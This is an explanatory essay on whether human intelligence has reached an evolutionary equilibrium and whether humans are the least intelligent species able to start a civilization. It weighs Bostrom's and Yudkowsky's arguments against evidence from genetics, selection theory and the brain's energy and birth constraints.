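# Is human intelligence at an evolutionary equilibrium, and are humans the least intelligent species that could start a civilization?

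## What the question is and the terms it needs

Human intelligence evolved over several million years. Farming, cities, writing and industry all appeared in the last 12,000 years or so, a very short time in evolutionary terms. Researchers disagree about whether average human intelligence was still rising when that period began or had levelled off long before.

The answer bears on how special the present human level of intelligence is. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that humans are about the least intelligent creatures able to start a technological civilization; organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s Superintelligence* reproduces the passage. He reasoned that if a less intelligent ancestor could have started one, it would have done so sooner. This is the minimum-intelligence argument. The threshold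 is the lowest level of intelligence at which a species can start a civilization. The argument depends on civilization developing faster than intelligence evolves. Evolution changes average intelligence slowly, while people went from the first fields to the first factories in a few hundred generations. A species that passes the threshold should therefore have its civilization before evolution makes it much more intelligent.

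That reasoning only works if human intelligence was still rising at the time. Suppose it had levelled off 200,000 years ago. People would then have been intelligent enough for civilization for nearly all of that time, and something else, such as the climate, the number of people or inherited know-how, must have held them back. They might also be well above the minimum intelligence that civilization requires. Whether intelligence has levelled off also bears on how much higher it could go, but a trait can level off well below its maximum.

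### The timeline

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, though the date is still disputed. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* dates the split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago, and *The complete sequence and comparative analysis of ape sex chromosomes* to roughly 7 million. In *Parting ways*, d’Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026) pooled 41 estimates from whole-genome studies, after dropping those that well-accepted fossils rule out, and got 8.0 million years, with only a 0.5% chance that the true date is 7.0 million or more recent. Genetic dates depend on an assumed mutation rate, which is slower in species with long generations, and a calculation that ignores this gives too recent a date. The choice of date hardly matters for the present question, because on any of them farming has existed for about 0.2% of the time since the split,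 or less.

The starting date for "modern humans" depends on which fossils and traits count as modern. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* (Hublin, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2026) counts the fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which are about 300,000 years old, as the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) treats the Jebel Irhoud people as a separate group and starts the species about 230,000 years ago, with a fossil from Ethiopia. The Moroccan skulls have modern faces but long, low braincases, and *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber, 2023) dates the rounded modern braincase to only about 100,000 years ago.

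The later dates are firmer. People began farming in a dozen separate centres from about 12,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution began in Britain in the late 1700s (Longman and Shaw, 2025, *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*).

| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 7 million | 100% |
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million | 47% |
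| First *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 4% |
| Farming | 12,000 | 0.17% |
| Industry | 250 | 0.004% |

At 25 to 30 years a generation, farming began 400 to 480 generations ago, and industry 8 to 10.

### Test scores and genes

In research on living people, intelligence means performance on cognitive tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviews more than a century of this research. The oldest finding in this field is that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on the others. A single general factor, *g*, accounts for around 40% of the differences between people across a varied set of tests, though nobody knows what produces it. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, the usual unit of spread) of 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

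An IQ score shows where a person ranks among other people. It does not measure an amount of ability the way centimetres measure length. The scale has no true zero, so an IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70 in any useful sense. An IQ for *Homo erectus* has no agreed meaning. Average scores can also change without genetic change. They rose through the middle half of the twentieth century, much too fast for natural selection to explain, and Deary and colleagues still call the cause mysterious.

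Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular group at a particular time, that is associated with genetic differences among the group's members. Deary and colleagues put the heritability of intelligence at about 50% across studies of all ages, with estimates as low as 20–30% in children and 70% or slightly more in adults. A group's average can change even when heritability is high. If every child in a group ate better, scores could rise across the group while heritability stayed the same.

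Geneticists look for the variants responsible using genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test whether the trait is associated with each of hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs. The first sizeable GWAS of intelligence, in 2011, found no significant associations. *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026) covered 490,700 people, partly by estimating scores for participants who had never taken the test, and found 620 associated variants. A common variant typically shifts a person's score by less than a tenth of an SD. Together, the common variants in that study account for about 16% of the variation, far short of the 60–80% that twin and sibling studies attribute to genes.

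A polygenic score adds up the genetic variants a person carries, each weighted by its estimated association with the trait. In the studies that Deary and colleagues review, such scores predicted 4–7% of the variation in intelligence in new samples, and 10.6% in the best case, all among people of European ancestry. These predictions are too weak to be useful in practice for an individual. Averages over many people are less noisy, so researchers also calculate polygenic scores for ancient populations.

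### How selection moves an average

Animal breeders have a simple equation for how far a trait will shift in one generation:

R = h² × S

R is the response, the change in the average from one generation to the next. h² is the heritability, strictly only the part due to genetic effects that add together, since those pass predictably from parent to child. S is the selection differential, which is the average of the parents, weighted by their number of children, minus the average of everyone in their generation.

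If a population has an average IQ of 100 and its parents, weighted this way, average 101, then S is 1 point. With a heritability of 0.5, the children will average 100.5, provided they grow up in the same conditions as their parents.

A gain of half a point a generation would add 200 points over 400 generations, which plainly did not happen. To raise the average by one SD, 15 points, over the 400 generations since farming began, R need only be 0.0375 points a generation and S only 0.075 points, or 1/200 of an SD. By a rough calculation, a survey would need well over 100,000 people to tell an S that small from zero. Selection too weak for anyone living through it to notice could therefore have changed human intelligence a good deal since farming began, or over any comparable period before it.

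The equation needs the heritability for the population it is applied to. The heritabilities above come from people alive now, and nobody knows the figure for ice age hunter-gatherers. The equation also assumes that ability, or the genes behind it, causes the difference in family size. If being well fed in childhood leads people both to score higher and to have more children, S is positive but the next generation inherits no advantage. There is no sign that learning ability is a special kind of trait that selection cannot change. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* reports ample genetic variation for learning in natural populations of fruit flies, most of it additive, and concludes that learning would respond to selection. Earlier selection experiments on fruit flies and honeybees support this conclusion.

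### What "not rising" can mean

Average intelligence could stop changing for at least three reasons, which have very different implications for how much further it could rise.

Intelligence may already be at the level that leaves the most surviving children. A bigger or busier brain needs more food, and past some point the extra ability no longer makes up for that. People well above or well below the average then leave fewer descendants. Biologists call this stabilizing selection, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* describes it as the most studied model of selection acting directly on a trait. The forces on the trait balance, so S is zero and selection no longer moves the average. This is an evolutionary equilibrium in the plainest sense. More intelligence would then mean giving up something elsewhere in the body, unless the old drawback has since gone away, as the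 difficulty of getting extra food largely has in rich countries.

But S can also stay above zero for many generations without raising average intelligence. Suppose selection adds a tenth of a point each generation and new harmful mutations remove a tenth of a point. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* describes this account, which it credits to Penke and colleagues. So many genes affect intelligence that it is a large target for mutation, and selection removes harmful variants no faster than new ones arise. The result is a mutation-selection balance, and the loss of function from the harmful variants people still carry is their mutation load. More intelligence would still improve survival and reproduction, and a person with fewer of these variants would be more capable without the drawbacks of a bigger brain. The average would then stay flat even though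 large unexploited gains remained, meaning increases that are genetically possible but that evolution has not made.

Or selection may be too weak to matter, perhaps because being cleverer made little difference, for long stretches of prehistory, to how many children a person raised. Even when intelligence does affect reproduction, selection on each genetic variant can be too weak, because thousands of variants share the effect. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection on a variant once the difference the variant makes to reproduction falls below about 1/(2N), where N is the number of breeding adults. For 10,000 adults, that is one part in 20,000. *Evolution and dysfunction of human cognitive and social traits* notes that random events can carry some harmful variants of small effect to high frequency in this way. Strictly speaking, "equilibrium" is a misnomer in this case, because nothing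 is in balance.

*The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* argues that strict neutrality, meaning no selection on intelligence at all, is unlikely because *g* goes with lower mortality, better health and higher status, and people prefer it in a mate. This is a fair point, but the health studies come from modern societies. They also follow people for decades, and a death at 70 has little effect on how many children someone has. We can only guess whether the same links held among foragers 50,000 years ago.

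### What "takeoff" can mean

Writers date humanity's "takeoff" anywhere from nearly two million years ago to the age of steam, depending on what they mean by the term.

Some people use "civilization" to mean cumulative culture, the habit of building on what earlier people worked out. Weber describes culture as a second inheritance system on top of the genes, and a faster one because skills can pass between unrelated people. It is hard to say when cumulative culture began. Stone hand axes worked on both sides, which untrained people today struggle to make, appear 1.7 to 1.8 million years ago, while the first hints of ornaments come about 130,000 years ago. Human biology was clearly still changing at the earlier date. *Homo ergaster*, the African species usually credited with those axes, had an average brain volume of about 825 ml, compared with 1,330 ml in people today, according to Tattersall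 and colleagues.

Takeoff is more often dated to the start of farming, and this is the better default because human technology and population both began to grow fast and steadily then. Longman and Shaw describe how food surpluses allowed larger settlements, which allowed specialised trades, and how population growth became much steadier than it had been among foragers. If takeoff began 12,000 years ago, the delay to explain is the nearly 290,000 years in which *Homo sapiens* existed without farming.

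Others mean industry, because the economy now grows so much faster than it once did. According to estimates from Bostrom's book, reproduced on organism.earth, a few hundred thousand years ago it would have taken humanity about a million years to add enough productive capacity to feed another million people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC it took two centuries, and the modern world economy does it in ninety minutes. These are absolute amounts, so part of the acceleration comes from the economy being larger. If takeoff means industry, there is a further delay of nearly 12,000 years to explain. For much of that time, several societies had farms, cities and writing but did not industrialise.

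### What survives of ancient minds

No one has tested the intelligence of an extinct population. A skull preserves endocranial volume, the volume of the space inside it, which closely tracks brain size but is a poor guide to what the brain could do. Tattersall and colleagues, who tabulate these volumes for some twenty extinct species and groups, concede that casts of the braincase have not come close to providing even basic information about brain function or intelligence. Weber explicitly uses skull volume as a proxy for cognitive performance, but among living people, brain size correlates only modestly with test scores.

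Tools and ornaments are a different kind of evidence, since somebody had to think of them. But Weber admits that there is no scale for comparing a hand axe with an ivory figurine. An artefact also sets only a lower bound on its maker's ability. People who never planted a field may still have been able to work out how.

Ancient DNA provides indirect numerical estimates of intelligence. *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* relies on markers that explain at most 5.2% of the variation in intelligence among living people. An estimate made this way for someone who died 8,000 years ago is a prediction of how carriers of those variants would score, assuming each variant had the same effect then as it has now.

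## The case that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilization

Bostrom wrote that humans are probably the "stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". He added that they fill this niche "because we got there first" (quoted on organism.earth), not because they are the best possible fit for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, made a related claim a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013). He considered whether humans owe their lead over chimpanzees to one-time gains, such as becoming able to pass on knowledge through speech. He was willing to believe that human ancestors had crossed such thresholds, but doubted that "such a young species as ours" was already 99% over one, rather than 10% or 0.03%. Bostrom compares human intelligence with the minimum for civilization, while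 Yudkowsky asks how much of the benefit of crossing a threshold humans have gained so far. Humans could be well above the minimum and still have most of the benefit ahead of them. Both writers rely on the idea that humans have not been this intelligent for long.

*How minimal is our intelligence?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, uses history to test the idea that a more intelligent species would have started civilization sooner. It begins with Ur, a trading village in Mesopotamia 6,000 years ago, and examines how much the timing of civilization depended on IQ rather than other factors.

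In 2025 the argument came up again in an online debate about whether gene editing could make people much more intelligent. A sceptic reasoned that natural selection has favoured intelligence for millions of years and must already have made the easy improvements. A supporter of gene editing replied that human intelligence is not at an evolutionary equilibrium, and gave the minimum-intelligence argument as a reason to expect this even before looking at evidence from skulls or genomes. This goes further than Bostrom, who used the argument only to say where humans stand relative to the minimum.

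### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. There is a threshold for starting a civilization.
2. Human ancestors began below it and rose to it in small steps.
3. Genetic change raises average intelligence slowly.
4. Takeoff follows soon after a species crosses the threshold, and civilization then develops much faster than genes change.

If all of these are true, people were only slightly above the threshold when they began to farm, and they still are.

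Few people would deny that civilization requires some minimum level of intelligence. Yudkowsky suggests that even if a device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, so that they could build on each other's knowledge, chimpanzees would probably still never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. But the threshold may be gradual. Suppose one population has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting to farm in each generation, and a less able one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. At 25 years per generation, the first would take about 25,000 years on average and the second about 250,000. The less able population could start a civilization, but it would probably evolve into something more able first. If the threshold is gradual, "the least intelligent species that could start a civilization" has no exact meaning, and one can say only that civilization becomes likely over some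 range of ability.

Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* disputes the claim that ability rose in small steps. It draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among eight major transitions in evolution, along with the origins of sexual reproduction and multicellular life. On this account, human intelligence is not on the same scale as the cleverness of other primates, and only a discontinuity could have produced it. That would weaken the minimum-intelligence argument, because a species whose intelligence rose in a jump may have ended up far above the minimum.

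In an earlier essay, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests that one improvement to the brain made another possible, which made another possible, so that selection working at a steady pace produced what looks from a distance like a sudden jump. Anatomy gives this some support. He notes that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains and contain little that is obviously new, which fits a series of modest changes better than a sudden new organ. A cascade would still be a problem for the minimum-intelligence argument, because if it was under way when human ancestors crossed the threshold, their ability would have kept rising quickly afterwards.

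How slow is genetic change? For a single new mutation, there is a standard formula. If carriers leave a fraction *s* more offspring than average, and the population has N members, the mutation takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to spread to everyone. Yudkowsky's example is a mutation with a 3% advantage in a population of 500,000, which takes 875 generations. That is 22,000 to 26,000 years, roughly twice the time since the first farms. A new mutation with this advantage also has only about a 6% chance (2*s*) of spreading at all, since chance eliminates most new mutations while they are still rare. And a mutation that only helps people who already carry some other mutation has to wait until that one is common. Complicated new machinery in the brain therefore takes a very long time to evolve.

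Average intelligence can change faster than this. It depends on thousands of variants that are already in circulation, and selection can make all the helpful ones slightly more common at once, without any of them spreading to everyone. Selection too weak for anyone to notice could therefore add an SD in 400 generations. So the premise that genes change slowly is reliable for new kinds of mental ability but much less reliable for the average level of existing abilities.

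The weakest premise is that civilization takes off soon after a species becomes intelligent enough for it. History since the first farms shows how quickly civilization develops once it has begun, but not how long a capable species takes to begin. Yudkowsky himself, writing about the last thousand years, points out that discoveries have to come in order, and that nobody can invent the transistor before somebody has discovered electricity. The same was presumably true of foragers, so the wait could be long. Farmers need harvesting tools, ways to store grain and a detailed knowledge of wild plants. However clever their ancestors were, they may have needed thousands of years to accumulate all this, with many losses along the way.

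### How far above the threshold

A simple model shows how much depends on the length of that wait. If average intelligence rises at a constant rate, then

overshoot = gain per generation × generations since the crossing

where the overshoot is the distance between the average and the threshold. Suppose the gain is 0.0001 SD per generation. This is an assumption and not a measurement, but it is not an especially low figure: kept up for the whole 7 million years since the split from chimpanzees, it would add 28 SD. If people crossed the threshold 10,000 years ago, 400 generations have passed and the overshoot is 0.04 SD, or 0.6 of an IQ point. If they crossed it 100,000 years ago, the overshoot is 0.4 SD, or 6 points. The table adds two faster rates and a crossing at the time of the first *Homo sapiens*.

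| Gain per generation | Crossed 10,000 years ago | Crossed 100,000 years ago | Crossed 300,000 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.4 SD | 1.2 SD |
| 0.0005 SD | 0.2 SD | 2 SD | 6 SD |
| 0.0025 SD | 1 SD | 10 SD | 30 SD |

Bostrom's conclusion looks plausible across the top row. Even a wait of 300,000 years leaves people only 18 IQ points above the minimum, roughly the gap between an average person and someone in the top eighth of the population. The bottom row uses the rate that would add one SD over the time since farming began. Over 300,000 years, that rate would add 30 SD, or 450 IQ points, which is absurd. If selection on intelligence was ever that fast, it cannot have stayed so for long.

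Bursts of faster evolution are possible. Yudkowsky mentions a 2007 claim by Hawks and colleagues that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since the start of agriculture. He suspects that much of this change affected traits such as the ability to digest milk and wheat, and skin colour at different latitudes. He must be largely right, because a hundredfold increase on 0.0001 SD per generation would have added 4 SD in 400 generations if all of it had affected intelligence. But a small part of such an acceleration would be enough to move people from the top row of the table to the middle one.

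A small overshoot can also matter more than it seems to. Civilization may depend less on the average person than on the number of unusually able people, since others can copy inventions they could never have made. In a population with the present average and spread, about 1 person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If the average were 0.4 SD (6 points) lower, only about 1 in 3,000 would reach that level. If takeoff needs a certain number of such people living within reach of one another, that difference could determine whether it happens, and so could a fourfold increase in population with no change in intelligence.

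The model covers only what people inherit. Well-fed, schooled people may perform far above the first farmers while carrying much the same genes, as the twentieth-century rise in test scores suggests. The claim that humans are barely intelligent enough for civilization therefore has to be about their inherited capacity under the conditions in which the first farmers grew up.

### Would an equilibrium be a coincidence?

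The supporter of gene editing in the 2025 debate extended the argument to conclude that human intelligence was probably still rising when people became able to farm. If human intelligence is at an equilibrium, it is at a ceiling, the level at which selection stops raising the average. If the minimum-intelligence argument is also right, human intelligence is just above the threshold for starting a civilization, so the ceiling must be just above the threshold too. But the two levels seem to depend on different things. The ceiling depends on factors such as the energy a brain uses, about 20% of the body's total according to Yudkowsky, and the difficulty of giving birth to babies with large heads. The threshold depends on what it takes to plant, store, build and teach. It would therefore be a remarkable coincidence if the two levels were so close together.

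How surprising a ceiling just above the threshold would be depends on which ceilings were likely to begin with. Suppose the ceiling was equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10 SD above the threshold. The chance that it falls within 0.4 SD of the threshold is then 4%. But most species level off far below the threshold, which suggests that high ceilings are rare. If each further SD makes a ceiling half as likely, the chance rises to 24%. Only species that cross the threshold can ask how far above it they are. Just as most people taller than two metres are only a few centimetres taller, a species that crosses the threshold may well cross it only narrowly. A ceiling slightly above the threshold would still be a little surprising, but not enough to settle anything.

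An evolutionary ceiling on intelligence could also be causally linked to the threshold for civilization. Once people are good at learning from each other, a person of ordinary ability can copy the best hunter's methods, and being cleverer than the neighbours may bring fewer extra children than before. Selection for intelligence would then weaken at about the point where culture becomes powerful, which is also roughly where civilization becomes possible. This would fit well with a theory like Maynard Smith's, which treats language as the great dividing line. But culture might equally have strengthened selection for intelligence. Yudkowsky thinks that the more human ancestors did with their brains, the more their competition with one another depended on thinking. Neither possibility is far-fetched, and the coincidence argument works only if culture's weakening effect on selection is absent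 or small.

A long wait before takeoff weakens the argument more. If people had crossed the threshold 300,000 years ago and gained 0.0005 SD per generation, they would have reached a ceiling 2 SD higher after 4,000 generations, or 100,000 years. They would then have stayed there for about 188,000 years before anyone farmed. In this scenario, intelligence is at an equilibrium and people are 30 IQ points above the minimum. There is no coincidence to explain, because the ceiling is far above the threshold. The scenario only requires that something other than ability held back farming for most of that time. The usual candidate is the climate of the last ice age, but defenders of the argument reply that this ice age began only about 115,000 years ago.

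So the coincidence argument cannot by itself show that intelligence was still rising. It depends on the wait having been short, and the main reason to think it was short is the belief that people had only just become intelligent enough. Someone who starts out believing the wait was long can explain the same dates just as well.

Humans could be both barely intelligent enough for civilization and at an evolutionary equilibrium, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence against the other. If the ceiling lies just above the threshold for civilization, then Bostrom is right that humans are close to the minimum, even if they reached their present level 200,000 years ago and have stayed there since.

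### The least intelligent that did, and the least intelligent that could

Only one species has started a technological civilization, so humans are trivially both the least and the most intelligent species to have done it. Bostrom's claim is about which species could have started one, and the evidence for that is much thinner. At most, the argument shows that earlier members of the human line, given their bodies and way of life, could not have started a civilization with much less intelligence. It cannot show how much intelligence a different kind of animal would need.

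Civilization may require much besides intelligence. The biologist E. O. Wilson, quoted in Scientific American's *Universality of Preadaptation for the Human Condition*, described human evolution as a path through a maze in which each step depended on earlier ones. By his account, *Homo sapiens* is the only large mammal to have made every one of the "lucky turns". The article gives the example of pigs, whose descendants could one day live in water but will never fly, because of the traits pigs have already evolved. The intelligence needed to start a civilization therefore depends on a species' other traits. A species without hands might be more intelligent than any human and still never make a tool, while one with better hands, longer lives, or larger and more peaceful groups might need less intelligence than humans did.

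Language is the hardest case, because the lack of it could have held human ancestors back, or it could be a product of their intelligence. Yudkowsky explores this in a long imagined debate. One side supposes a population of a hundred million whose achievements depend on how much thinking its members can pool. Going from no sharing to 1% might multiply the results far more than going from 1% to 99%, so a thousand individuals who share a little could achieve more than a hundred million who share nothing. If so, the first real language would have mattered more than any later gain in brainpower, and human ancestors could have been intelligent enough for civilization long before they could talk well enough for it. The other side asks why the printing press then seems to have done more for civilization than speech or writing did, if most of the gain came from the first step beyond no sharing. The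 question is fair, but printing reached a much larger population, with far more knowledge to share.

Yudkowsky is less persuaded by the idea that humans crossed a threshold of general reasoning beyond which a mind can understand anything. A chimpanzee cannot grasp the number thirty-seven, but many people have also tried and failed to learn linear algebra, and some probably never could. For that subject, at least, the line between minds that can learn it and minds that can't seems to fall in the middle of the human range. This is some of the better evidence that people are only just intelligent enough for a civilization with advanced mathematics. It is much weaker evidence that they are only just intelligent enough for farming, which people of all levels of ability practise.

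Luck may also have played a part. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* discusses the "Great Filter", the idea that something must stop almost all life from becoming technological and spreading through space, since nobody has seen signs of such life elsewhere. If the step to human intelligence was wildly improbable, people would still find that it had happened on their own planet, because nobody would exist to notice its absence on the others. Yudkowsky answers with a result that he traces to the economist Robin Hanson, and illustrates it with lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks, when every lock takes more than five hours on average. The few who succeed will have opened their locks at roughly even intervals, whichever locks were hardest. By the same reasoning, the very improbable steps in evolution should be spread far apart over the billions of years of life on Earth. One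 is therefore unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus*, an early human relative with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and modern people.

That supports a fairly smooth rise towards the threshold. It also limits what could have kept capable people from farming. A wait of up to 290,000 years is shorter still, so farming probably did not depend on a very unlikely event. The fact that it began separately in a dozen places also suggests this. An ordinary obstacle, such as a bad climate or too few people, could still have lasted that long.

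## The case that evolution has already optimized human intelligence

The sceptic in the 2025 debate about gene editing drew on *Innate* (2018), a book by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell. In a passage that Jeung reprints in *Humankind's "Cognitive Niche" Gave Us Culture, Says Author of 'Innate'*, Mitchell describes a snowball effect. As human ancestors became better at abstract thought, language emerged, and children could build on what their parents knew. Intelligence became far more advantageous than before, and each gain made the next more valuable, so selection strongly favoured any mutation that increased it. Mitchell suggests, without choosing between them, that this may have ended because heads became too big for the birth canal or because the brain needed too much energy.

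Mitchell (2012) argues in *The genetics of stupidity* that the mutations that raised human intelligence spread to everyone, so they cannot explain why people differ now. A new mutation in one of the same genes is unlikely to help, because there are far more ways to damage a working system than to improve it. Most of the remaining differences would then come from variants that lower intelligence. In a later remark quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Observations on the heritability of intelligence* (2018), Mitchell adds that new mutations work against any selection to raise intelligence.

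Mitchell also cited the failure of early genome-wide association studies (GWAS) to find common variants linked to intelligence. That argument no longer holds, because later studies have found hundreds. This does not refute his view, since a common variant can still be slightly harmful. His account also mixes two explanations for a plateau in intelligence, the disadvantages of a bigger brain and a mutation-selection balance, and only the first implies that any further gain would have a drawback.

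### Algernon's law

Yudkowsky (1996) stated the general argument in *Algernon's Law*: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Algernon is the laboratory mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last. The reasoning is that if a single mutation could make people much more intelligent without any drawback, it would already have occurred and spread. Since people have no such mutation, any that did occur must have had a drawback that outweighed the benefit.

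Such a mutation would have had time to spread. With a 1% advantage in a population of 10,000 adults, it would take about 1,800 generations, or 46,000 years, to reach everyone. But it may never have occurred. Each time a parent passes on a particular letter of DNA, the chance that it changes to one particular other letter is about 1 in 250 million. Ten thousand adults carry 20,000 copies of each gene, so the mutation would occur about once in 12,500 generations, and chance would eliminate it 98% of the time. One that spread would therefore arise about once in 16 million years, which is more than twice the time since the split from chimpanzees. If any of a hundred different mutations would have the same effect, that falls to about once in 160,000 years. Algernon's law is therefore most convincing for changes that many mutations could produce, such as a slightly larger brain.

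The argument mostly doesn't apply to small improvements, because they spread slowly. Suppose an extra standard deviation (SD) of intelligence led to 5% more surviving children, and a genetic variant adds 0.02 SD. The variant's advantage is then 0.1%. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) reports that a variant with that advantage takes 9,200 generations to go from 0.01% of a population to 50%, or 230,000 years at 25 years a generation. (The paper calls the variant recessive, but the figure is right only for a variant that has its effect in a single copy.) Many such variants could still be spreading today.

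Yudkowsky also thought evolution could still slowly raise average IQ. He described the brain as both still evolving and at a local optimum, a state that no small change would improve. The sceptic in the 2025 debate needed a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's law, which is about large, simple changes.

### The evolutionary optimality challenge

Bostrom, who also made the minimum-intelligence argument, helped turn this reasoning into a test for any proposed improvement to the human body. The test, which first appeared in 2009 in Bostrom and Sandberg's *The Wisdom of Nature*, is to ask why people have not already evolved that way if the change would be beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues think we should take the question seriously because even ordinary medicine, which only tries to repair the body, often does harm. But they also think the question sometimes has a good answer.

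Conditions may have changed. In rich countries, for instance, a brain that needs more food is no longer a danger. People also now need skills such as reading and algebra, which nobody needed 50,000 years ago. Selection therefore never favoured those skills in particular, and quite small changes to the brain might improve them a great deal.

Intelligence may also have led people to have fewer children. In *Why isn't Everyone a Genius?*, the economist David Friedman suggests that more intelligent people are better at noticing when their own happiness conflicts with having as many children as possible, and at choosing happiness. This is plausible for people with access to contraceptives, but foragers had fewer ways to act on such a choice, so the effect on them was probably smaller.

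Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. No animal could grow a silicon chip in its head, however useful the chip might be. Evolution can also fail to reach a better design when the intermediate steps are harmful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the appendix, which people might be better off without. A smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so shrinking it gradually would increase the risk of infection before eliminating it. And some useful variants may not have had enough time to spread.

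A supporter of gene editing can use any of these answers. The first matters most for the question of equilibrium, because a supporter who uses it accepts that selection once reached a balance and argues only that the balance is out of date. Whether selection did reach a balance depends on how large the drawbacks of intelligence were.

### Food, childhood and birth

The brain makes up only about 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, or 300 kilocalories a day for someone who burns 1,500. In newborns the share is 60% according to Bostrom and colleagues, and 65% according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. According to the same article, the brains of other great apes use about 9% of the calories they burn. These apes already have to forage for up to eight hours a day. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel believes that human ancestors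 could support larger brains only because they learned to cook, which makes more of the energy in food available. She dates this to around 1.5 million years ago, though other researchers think people mastered fire much later. If she is right that cooking mattered this much, the limit that food sets on brain size rose whenever people found a better way to eat.

A participant in the 2025 debate objected that people with higher IQs do not seem to have brains that use more energy. Research has not settled this. In *Toward a molecular biology of human intelligence*, Gargus and Haier treat the brain's demand for energy as central to explaining intelligence. A commentary on their paper, *Those evenings of the brain when not a moon disclose a sign*, points to competing explanations.

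The link between intelligence and the brain's energy use might be too weak to notice. Bostrom and colleagues put the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability at about 0.4, near the top of published estimates. The standard deviation of brain volume is roughly 10% of the average, so people who score one standard deviation higher on cognitive ability would have brains about 4% larger on average. The extra tissue would use 12 more kilocalories a day, less than a mouthful of bread provides.

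Raising a whole population's intelligence by one SD through brain size alone would take much more energy. If an extra SD of volume adds 0.4 SD of ability, brains would need to be 25% larger and would use an extra 75 kilocalories per person per day, which could matter when food was scarce. But with a correlation of 0.4, brain size accounts for only 16% of the variance in ability, and selection could have favoured other traits that raise intelligence instead. So although energy use is a good reason for brains to stop growing, it is a much weaker reason for intelligence to stop rising.

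Big brains also take a long time to grow. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025), in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, report that human brain volume peaks at about age 12 in recent scanning studies, although older work had estimated that 90–100% of growth happened before age 7. Chimpanzees reach adult brain size between ages 2 and 5. A long childhood was dangerous for foragers. For example, if 2% of children died each year, delaying adulthood by a year would reduce the number who survived to become parents by 2%, and few single genetic variants could make up for that. This disadvantage applies to variants that work by prolonging growth. A variant that improved the connections between brain cells might not delay adulthood at all.

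Walking upright limits the width of the pelvis, and so the size of a baby's head at birth. Head width increases only with the cube root of volume, so a newborn with a 10% larger brain needs a head about 3% wider, or roughly 3 millimetres. Before surgical delivery was available, a head a few millimetres too wide could kill both mother and child. The brain can grow more after birth instead, but that means a longer childhood.

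The same participant in the debate said that IQ shows no link to head size at birth either. Bostrom and colleagues cite evidence that heavier newborns have a cognitive advantage later, so size at birth does seem somewhat related to ability. But birth weight also depends on the mother's health and diet, and it does not measure head size. The objection is reasonable even if the link is not exactly zero, because the human brain grows mostly after birth, and any variant that raises intelligence without enlarging the newborn's head avoids the problem.

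### Limits of wiring and signalling

Scientific American describes further limits, which come from physics and would apply even if food and childbirth were no obstacle. Brain cells send signals along thin fibres called axons, and in a larger brain the signals have further to travel. A thicker axon carries them faster, but doubling its width doubles the energy it uses and adds only about 40% to the speed. Thicker axons also take up more space. In species with larger brains, the wiring fills a larger share of the volume, leaving a smaller share for the parts of cells that do the computing.

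The alternative is to make the brain's parts smaller and pack them more tightly. Primates already do this unusually well. Humans fit 86 billion brain cells into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent would need a 45-kilogram brain to hold that many. But axons cannot shrink much further. They carry signals using tiny protein gates, which heat can open by accident. These errors cancel out when an axon has enough gates, but the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators calculated that an axon 150 to 200 nanometres across has so few that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than a hundred.

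These are hard limits on the parts of a brain, but we can infer less from them about the whole. People with an IQ of 145, three SD above the average, have the same kinds of axons as everyone else, so that level of intelligence is physically possible with ordinary human cells. Part of the difference may be in how their brains are laid out. Scientific American reports that people with more direct routes between brain areas had higher IQs in one brain-imaging study and better working memory in another. Direct routes need long axons, which use a lot of energy, and communication already uses four-fifths of the energy in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. So the average person's brain may have a layout that saves energy but is less than the best possible for intelligence. This view predicts that kind of trade-off, but the limit would again be the supply of food rather than physics.

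### Illness and other people

Friedman compares a very intelligent person to a racing car, which breaks down more often than a family car because it works only if every part is exactly right. Similarly, genes that could produce a genius might more often produce someone with a serious mental illness or disability. In the 2025 debate, people gave autism as an example, and one cited a study in which men with an IQ above 126 were about 30% more likely to have an autistic child, even after adjusting for their age. However, scores on a test of technical comprehension seem to account for most of that association, so the risk may be linked more to a particular interest in how things work than to intelligence in general.

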